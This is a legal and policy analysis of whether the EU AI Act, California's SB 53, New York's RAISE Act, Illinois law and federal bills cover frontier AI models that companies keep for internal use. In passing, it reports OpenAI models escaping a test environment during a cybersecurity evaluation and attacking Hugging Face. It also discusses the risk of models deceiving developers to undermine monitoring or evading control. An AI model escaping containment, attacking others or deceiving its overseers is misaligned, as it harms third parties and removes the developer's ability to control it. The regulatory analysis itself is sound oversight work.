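Once a model is public, outsiders can correct some of the compute threshold's mistakes, for example by alerting a regulator that a supposedly small model is unusually good at hacking. The Commission's power to designate a model depends on somebody having this kind of evidence. Outsiders can't test a model that stays inside its company, so if the threshold misclassifies it, the mistake is likely to go uncorrected.

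More efficient training is the most serious problem for compute thresholds, because it can keep a model out of the law altogether, and internal models may be speeding up the efficiency gains. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview did not double the company's pace of progress, but it later stated in its stock market filing that it might soon reach its threshold for such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation of the company as showing that it already has. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the compute needed for a given ability would halve every four months instead of every eight, falling eightfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. A company's internal research model could then help keep its successor below the compute threshold for regulation.

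A filing about training compute would also leave out the extra computation a model uses during deployment inside the company. The developer usually has far more chips than any customer, and can let a model work on a problem for days or run thousands of copies. Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem if the developer keeps improving a model that staff already use, although requiring the developer to update the compute total would account for some of that.

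Distillation is mostly a concern at release, because a company can sell the small distilled model and keep the large model used to train it. It matters less for internal risk, because the large model is normally the more dangerous of the two and its own training compute should put it above the threshold.

Anthropic's published chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. McCandlish's statement about compute covered only released models, so it doesn't show whether any of the three passed 10^26.

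## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model that is never sold?

Chapter V of the European Union's AI Act, which contains the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, applies to companies that place such a model on the Union market. Passing 10^25 FLOP does not by itself bring a model under the Act. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, although the article on fines began to apply a year later. Lawyers disagree about whether the chapter covers a model that stays inside the company that built it.

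The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments postpone duties for high-risk AI systems and ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they leave the wording on internal use unchanged. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the first version of Pistillo's analysis, had described the problem seven months earlier.

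### Systems, models and the market

Article 2(1)(a) covers a company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, but for a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model it mentions only placing on the market. If a company connects its newest model to its code repository and gives the resulting coding assistant to its engineers, the assistant is a system and the network inside it is a model.

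Under Articles 3(9) to 3(11), "placing on the market" requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The coding assistant fits the words "own use" well, but the Act has no equivalent phrase for models.

If only the rules on systems applied, the company would have few duties. The demanding rules are for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a coding assistant would not normally be one. Article 4 would still require the company to support its employees' "AI literacy". But the duties to test a very capable model for systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents involving it are in Chapter V, and they depend on whether the model inside the assistant counts as being on the market.

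The question is harder to answer because Article 3(63), which defines a GPAI model, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exclusion clearly ends when a model is placed on the market, so a model that never is could remain excluded for as long as it exists.

Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering models that a company uses for the "sole purpose" of such activities, so a model that the company also uses to run its payroll would not qualify. The word "sole" does not appear in Article 3(63) itself. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

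The same recital contains two sentences that support opposite answers. The first treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The second exempts a company, "in any case", from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Much of the disagreement about internal deployment is about how much each sentence covers.

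### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

In the revised commentary of May 2026, Pistillo argues that a model needs computing power, access to a company's files and permission to act before it can write code or run experiments for the company's engineers. A company that adds these has built an AI system, and when it supplies that system to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, so Chapter V applies to it.

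Under this argument, the Act would exclude only models that a company has not yet built into a working system and put to use. That gap would be small, since almost any serious work requires such a system. The Act would in effect have an internal-use trigger for GPAI models, although Article 2 contains no such wording.

Pistillo also points out that, if the argument fails, the Act would cover a narrow internal tool built on a modest model but not an internal system built on the most capable model in the world. Lawmakers worried about systemic risk would hardly have wanted that. But they might have accepted it because, as Pistillo acknowledges, the Act's duties for GPAI models are in some ways a lighter version of those for systems.

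A wider reading of "placing on the market" would also lead to the same conclusion. The definition requires only supply in the course of a commercial activity, and an EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as such an activity. A company that gives its staff a model for their work might therefore be placing it on the market. Pistillo considers this less persuasive, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

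The European Commission's guidelines only partly support this wider meaning. Pistillo cites them as listing use for "internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market. But the July 2025 version limits this example to internal processes that Recital 97 does not exempt, namely those essential to serving third parties and those affecting people's rights.

Geography is a more practical difficulty, because many frontier developers are American. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone located in the EU who uses an AI system at work, so an engineer in Dublin could bring an American company's coding assistant within the Act. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems used abroad if their output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research system overseas and shares the results with its European staff. But both provisions concern systems, and the sentence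 in Recital 97 that extends coverage to the model applies only if the company puts its system into service. For a system the company uses itself, that has to happen "in the Union". A company might avoid meeting this condition by giving only its American offices access, and it is unclear how a court would treat results that reach Europe later.

Critics could also object that Pistillo's best argument depends on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but it covers models only when they are placed on the market, and a recital cannot add a second trigger. Pistillo uses the same principle to reject a broad research exemption in another recital. The likely reply is that Recital 97 only explains what placing a model on the market means. Pistillo speculates that lawmakers may have left "putting into service" out of the rule for models because the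 recital already dealt with the case. That is possible, but it would have been much safer to deal with it in the article.

### Readings that leave internal models outside

*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu, combines three definitions to reach the opposite conclusion, though it presents the result as open to interpretation. The definition of a GPAI model excludes research models that have not yet been placed on the market, a provider is someone who places a model on the market under its own name, and placing a model on the market means first making it available in the Union. A company that never makes its model available there is therefore not the provider of a GPAI model, so nobody owes the duties. Huxiu attributes this gap to drafters who had a finished, unchanging model in mind.

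Several of the duties also make little sense for an internal model. The European Commission explains that providers must write documentation because other companies need to understand a model before building it into their products, but no other company builds products on an internal model. Its developer would also have to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even though outsiders may not know the model exists. Even the definition of systemic risk refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

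The purpose of Chapter V favours applying its duties on risk and security to internal models. Stolen weights are as dangerous whether or not the developer had planned to sell access to them. Recital 110 also lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk, and developers usually do that work in-house. The chapter's purpose does not favour applying every duty to internal models, but the Act's definitions do not allow a court to apply some of the duties and not others.

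Developers can also point to Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this covers work on a model, not work the model does. On this reading, training and testing are exempt, but the exemption ends once staff start using the finished system, because the company has then put it into service. Recital 25 supports this view, since it requires a system put into service as a result of research to comply with the Act.

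Companies often move gradually from evaluating a model to using it internally. Anthropic, for example, described its pre-release snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as being for both internal use and evaluation. Evaluation would fall under Article 2(8), but ordinary use probably would not, and the same engineer may do both in one afternoon. A company could also argue that its model is intended to serve customers, so trying it out on staff does not yet count as first use for its intended purpose. This argument would be less convincing if the model had already spent three months writing a large share of the company's code.

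In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an internal-only research model. A cybersecurity evaluation is testing in any ordinary sense, but the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant the evaluation to stay inside such an environment, so it could argue that the exemption still applied even though the attack did real damage.

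Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. This is weak evidence that the Act required the report, since a company may report an incident voluntarily.

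### Scientific research and product research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, along with their output. The exemption has no time limit, so a company could use such a model for years without coming under the Act. If every AI laboratory could describe its internal models this way, Pistillo's argument would almost entirely fail.

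Pistillo considers the research exemption narrow because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A company must have built the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. That hardly describes a general-purpose model, which by definition can do a wide range of tasks. Under Recital 25, other systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research.

The research exemption in Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so a company might be able to use it by building its general model into a system designed only for research. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption would apply to that system. If it did, a company might gain the exemption by changing the tools around a model, whatever the model's general abilities.

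Even if a model does only research, its exemption depends on the kind of research. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system goes into service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines both.

Under REACH, scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes it as laboratory-scale work with measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Product research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. It can take place in a pilot plant or even in full production, for example when a company tries to improve its manufacturing process.

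Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. Two kinds of AI research seem to count as scientific under both. In one, researchers deliberately train a small model to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, to find out whether safety methods can detect or remove it. The other is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study how a network's internal computations produce its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained models resembling the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made the computations easier to follow. By contrast, finding a training method that fixes weaknesses in current products, or a way to use the company's chips more efficiently, would be product research.

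The comparison with chemicals works better for purpose than for scale. A tonne is a sensible limit for a chemical because people's exposure tends to grow with the quantity. AI has no obvious equivalent, and many pure science projects are enormous. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful because it focuses on what a model can access. An isolated model with a deliberate fault is much more controlled than an agent with access to the company's servers.

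Purpose is also hard to judge because a scientific result can later become a product. Suppose an internal model invents and tests a new learning method, and the company then uses the method in its next commercial model. The internal model's work might have been scientific at the time. Safety research raises a similar problem, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

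The AI Act is closer to REACH than to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in how it treats scientific research. A GDPR recital is more generous to companies because it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But the AI Act separates product-oriented research from science, and that separation would mostly disappear if science included technological development. If a court followed REACH, an AI company that uses a model to build a better model for sale would have difficulty claiming the scientific exemption.

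### When a model helps to build the next product

Such a company could still rely on Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote but does not consider whether it undermines the main argument, although the words "in any case" suggest that it applies even to a model built into a working system. Whether the exemption covers AI research depends on what "essential" means.

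Some cases are fairly clear. A model that screens customers' requests for dangerous content is essential to the service, even though customers never use it directly. A model that keeps the company's servers running is probably essential too, but one that summarises meetings is not essential. The exemption does not apply to a model the company uses to choose whom to hire or dismiss, because that model affects people's rights.

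A model that designs experiments, writes training code or generates data for the company's next product is harder to classify. A developer would emphasise the word "providing" and argue that customers could keep using the current product if the research model were switched off. The next product does not exist yet, so nobody is providing it. The developer could add that the model is useful but not essential, because human engineers would get the same results without it, only more slowly.

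A regulator would look at how the product was made. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview partly on text from other models, so without them it would have been a different model. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models. It made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. Switching off a system like that would make the next service slower or more expensive to produce, though it would not end any existing service.

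The developer's interpretation is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, at least where a model only speeds up research that people could do themselves. It becomes less convincing as a company relies more on the model. If engineers no longer understood the training code well enough to maintain it without AI, the company would struggle to argue that the model was only a convenience. The regulator also has a good case where a large unreleased model produces most of the training text for a smaller commercial model, because the commercial model's abilities come directly from the larger one.

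Even then, the date when the duties begin would be uncertain. A research model might become essential when it starts work on the next product, or only when that product goes on sale. In the second case, the duties for the research model would begin after it had done the work. The condition on people's rights could also delay the duties, since a company might believe that its model affects nobody outside the company until it breaks into somebody's computer.

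### Duties that begin with the first training run

If a company does plan to sell a model, the Act applies long before the model is placed on the market. Under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", which the European Commission defines as beginning with the large pre-training run. From then on, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Under Recital 115, providers should also ensure cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on, throughout the lifecycle where appropriate.

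The two-week period for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) can start before training does. If a company estimates on 1 March that a run starting in April will take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached it. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify.

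Strictly, though, a provider is a company that "places" a model on the market, and in March this company has not done so. The Commission's approach makes sense only if a company that intends to release a model is already its provider. On that reading, the Act has something like a development-stage trigger, but it depends on whether the developer plans to release the model months later.

Suppose the company intends to keep its model internal, trains it without notifying anyone and decides in October to sell it. It can send the notice in October and write the documentation before the launch. But it cannot go back and assess the risks of a training run that has finished, or protect weights that have been on a poorly secured server since the spring. If the company had instead planned to sell the model and dropped the plan halfway through training, its duties might lapse. The guidelines do not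 cover either case. An undecided company would be wise to act as though it will release the model.

### What the Code of Practice asks for, and when

The voluntary GPAI Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to assess and manage those risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development. Under a passage Pistillo quotes, they may continue to develop a model, offer it to customers or use it themselves only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. This could require a company to stop a training run months before any release.

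The Code also requires signatories to complete a safety framework, the general document on how they assess and manage systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before market placement. During development they run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a set amount or staff get wider access to the model. They don't have to complete the full risk assessment until just before market placement.

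The Model Report is also not due until then. The company uses it to describe the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, and to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the company places the model on the market, although it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. A company that begins using a model internally in July and releases it in October could therefore send the report in October. If internal use already counts as market placement, the report would be due in July.

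Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model much more capable. If the model is among their most capable on the market, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. On the narrow reading of the Act, neither duty would begin for a model that the company keeps to itself.

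The Code gives the AI Office some information about internal work. According to Pistillo, the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report on a commercial model could therefore reveal that a secret one is helping to improve it. But officials would learn much less from such an outline than from a report on the secret model itself.

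Pistillo also notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it. The Code's drafters evidently knew about internal use. But the Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not already cover.

### The same model with and without a release

The following table assumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by a company that has signed the Code and has staff using the model in the EU.

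| | If only an offer to outsiders counts as market placement | If internal use also counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model meant for release** | Notice within two weeks of the forecast; risk assessment and security from pre-training; documentation, training summary and Model Report by release | The same duties, but documentation, training summary and Model Report by the start of internal use |
| **Model meant to stay internal** | None of these duties | The same duties and dates as for a model meant for release |

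If a company plans to release a model, the dispute mostly affects when the paperwork is due. In a May 2026 report cited by Pistillo, METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, so the difference might often be about that long. But if the model never leaves the company, the outcome determines whether Chapter V requires anything at all.

The table also shows an incentive that lawmakers presumably did not intend. Under the narrow reading, a company that plans to sell its model must tell the Commission about it before training and protect it from the start. The company has neither duty if it plans to use an identical model only for its own research, even if it gives the model more computing power and fewer safeguards than any customer would get.

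### Who decides which reading is right

The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines, but each case needs a separate assessment, and the Commission may revise the guidelines as the technology and the market change.

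Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission has begun asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other companies, and that lawyers already contest the Act's reach. If the Commission fined a developer over an unreleased model, the developer could challenge the fine in court. The judges would then have to decide whether "purely internal processes" include building the next model.

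## What do current American laws and bills require for internal use?

California's SB 53 refers explicitly to internal use, whereas lawyers have to infer from the EU AI Act's recitals whether that law covers an internal model. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use several triggers, so a developer that never releases its model has some of the duties but not others.

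The table lists the main duties in SB 53, based on the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers are those with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Who owes it | What starts it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Starting a large enough training run | Does not apply |
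| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Starting a large enough training run | Does not apply |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Becoming a large frontier developer | The public, with redactions |
| Review risks and safeguards | Large developers, through the framework | A decision to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally" | The public sees a summary, if the developer deploys the model |
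| Summarise risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A state office, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident | A state office, in confidence |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Deploying a model to a third party | The public, with redactions |

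### Is starting a training run enough?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover a company that has hired the engineers and reserved the chips until it starts training. If a company plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and decides halfway through to add enough reinforcement learning to reach 1.1 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it changes its plan.

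On that day, the company takes on few duties. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

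The heavier duties also depend on revenue. This is a problem for internal models, because the law's internal-use duties then apply mostly to companies that already sell something. Suppose a start-up raises billions of dollars from investors, trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. Investment is not revenue, so the start-up is not a large frontier developer unless it belongs to a larger group whose revenue counts too. Without such a group, it doesn't have to publish a framework or tell the state anything about the risks of internal use.

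A large company training its first frontier model might also argue that it has no frontier model for a framework to cover until the training passes 10^26 operations. A court would probably reject this, because under the definition of a developer, a model counts as a frontier model while it is still being trained. The question hardly matters for a company that has already finished training a frontier model, because its framework should be in place before the next run begins.

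### The published framework

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. Three of them directly concern models still inside the company. The developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from staff as well as outsiders. It must also explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

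SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could promise to assess each model before any employee uses it, or only after a month of trials, and either promise could satisfy the law. But once a developer publishes its framework, failing to comply with it carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Because the promises are published, critics can also compare specific commitments across companies.

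The developer may also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that wanted to skip a review it had promised could therefore weaken that promise, start using the model and tell the public up to 30 days later.

### What does "extensively internally" mean?

SB 53 uses the phrase once, without defining it. It could refer to the number of employees using a model, the hours it runs or the importance of its work. These measures can conflict. Two thousand employees might use a model to edit emails, while three researchers leave another running for weeks with permission to start training runs. The first use is more extensive by headcount, but the second is probably more dangerous.

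Of the requirements for internal use, only the review is limited to extensive use. The passages on managing risks and summarising them for the state refer simply to "internal use", so they cover even a small pilot. A developer can run the pilot without the review but would need one before a wider rollout. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview before widespread internal use suggests how a company might apply this distinction.

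The review is also part of a "decision", so if staff take up a model gradually, the review may have no clear due date. Kwon and Casper list ambiguous scope among the gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight, and this phrase is a good example.

A developer can define "extensive" internal use in its framework, which it must then follow. If it doesn't define the term, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the use was extensive. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, which helps a little. But the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no general power under the act to define terms by regulation.

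California's yearly review of the law is unlikely to clarify "extensively internally" either, because the phrase is not among the definitions the review must cover. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page explains that the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could check.

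### What the state learns about internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page links to a secure portal for these summaries, so the system is in operation.

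This California duty comes closest to an internal-use trigger, but it follows a fixed schedule rather than starting when internal use begins. If the schedule is quarterly, staff could use a new model for nearly three months before a summary mentioned it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a full risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, including an argument for why the deployment is safe. California requires the developer only to summarise "any" assessments it has made, so a company that has made none could send nothing, although its framework should normally prevent that.

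The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with these confidential summaries. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help an attacker. But the office's annual public report, due from January 2027, covers only safety incidents, so the public won't get even anonymous totals on internal use. The act also doesn't give the office power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to stop the model's internal use.

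A developer must report critical safety incidents whether or not it has released the model. It has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and the state's form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

What counts as a critical safety incident is narrow:

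- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

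If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without killing or injuring anyone, as far as is known, so the incident could probably be reportable only if the models had also deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last item on the list is the most useful for internal models because it requires no injury, but the developer initially decides whether the model's behaviour was serious enough to qualify.

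The compute threshold also limits which incidents developers must report. They are encouraged, but not required, to report incidents with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish indicated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold. If so, the duty might not apply to those models.

Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection also covers warnings about the developer's smaller models, because this part of the law refers to foundation models in general. But it applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so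 an engineer without those responsibilities who notices something alarming has to rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

### The public report waits for a third party

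SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a model before or when deploying it. Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model by letting a third party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The report must describe the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on them, and practical details such as supported languages. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card.

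A company that sells software written by its model has probably not deployed the model, since customers receive only the model's output. It is less clear whether an AI laboratory deploys a model by giving it to a sister company in the same group. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold but doesn't address whether an affiliate is a third party. A large technology group could therefore use a model in several of its businesses and argue that it had never deployed the model.

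### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's framework and transparency report requirements as identical to California's. New York's wording differs slightly in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The act also uses the phrase "extensively internally" without defining it.

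The main addition is registration. Under the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The three verbs roughly correspond to duties that begin at development, at release and at internal use. The text does not define "operate", but the word would add little if it did not cover a company running its own model.

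The duty that applies at this early stage is very light. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about the model unless the regulator requires it. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes hands. A developer that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act gives no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

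New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. The regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to tell the state. The New York office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly allows the state to share incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention sharing the summaries.

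The office's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could define "extensively internally" without waiting for the legislature. Because the frameworks are so similar, a definition in New York might well influence how companies write their frameworks for California.

The act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model sold nationwide will almost certainly be covered. A research model that runs on servers in Texas for engineers in San Francisco may not be, though it might if even one employee uses it from a Manhattan office.

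### Illinois

Illinois followed with its own law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

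Section 18 of the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. As in New York, the statement identifies the company and its owners, but Illinois requires developers to renew it every year. Reports that Illinois regulates development are therefore correct, but during 2027 a company can comply with this rule by filing the statement and paying a fee.

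The same version defines a frontier developer differently from California. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute, but omits California's reference to compute the developer intends to use. A company a week into a very large run could therefore argue that it has not yet used enough. The better reading is probably that starting such a run is sufficient, since "initiates" would otherwise be redundant, but California's wording avoids the argument.

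From 2028, audits could make the duties on internal use much more meaningful. LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), confirms that the framework must address risks from internal use. Under the Senate's version, an auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, and would have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. If a company had promised to review each model before extensive internal use, the auditor could ask to see those reviews. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

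The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. But it would judge the developer mainly against the developer's own framework. If that framework defined "extensive use" so narrowly that no research model qualified, the developer could pass the audit without having reviewed any research models.

The Senate's version also required internal-use summaries every three months and incident reports within 72 hours. It gave the summaries no separate start date, which suggests that they begin in 2027, although the framework meant to produce the underlying assessments is not required until 2028. Large companies already have frameworks for California, so the mismatch may have little practical effect.

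Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in all of them. That seems right for models on sale but less convincing for internal models, since a company can choose which offices get access. California's SB 53 has no geographic limit like New York's, and many frontier developers are based in California, so it will often be the law that matters for internal use.

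### A federal duty to cooperate with testing

No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties. The proposals before Congress use quite different triggers, and those that would apply during development differ in more than strictness from those that would apply at release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. The bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duty to cooperate could begin while a company was still preparing to train, slightly before it would count as a developer under SB 53.

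The bill also prohibits a developer that isn't cooperating from deploying a system. It defines deploying as releasing, selling or providing access to the system "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition doesn't cover internal use. But a company that refused to cooperate would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day even if it never released anything. That is at least $365 million over a year, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

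The government would therefore have strong powers to examine an internal model but almost none to restrict its use. The programme would offer classified tests for dangers such as loss of control and deception, then give the developer a report recommending containment measures. Because the bill requires only participation, a developer whose model failed every test could ignore the recommendations and keep using the model, or even release it. The bill's sponsors intended the programme partly to gather evidence for a permanent system, which the department would have to propose to Congress within 360 days, including options for licensing.

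The phrase "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers purely internal models. A company might claim that a research tool used only by its own staff is not for use in commerce, though this would be hard to defend if the staff worked in several states or used the tool to build products for national sale.

The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, which SB 53 largely does not cover. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

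### A ban on development

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level of cognitive performance would also count.

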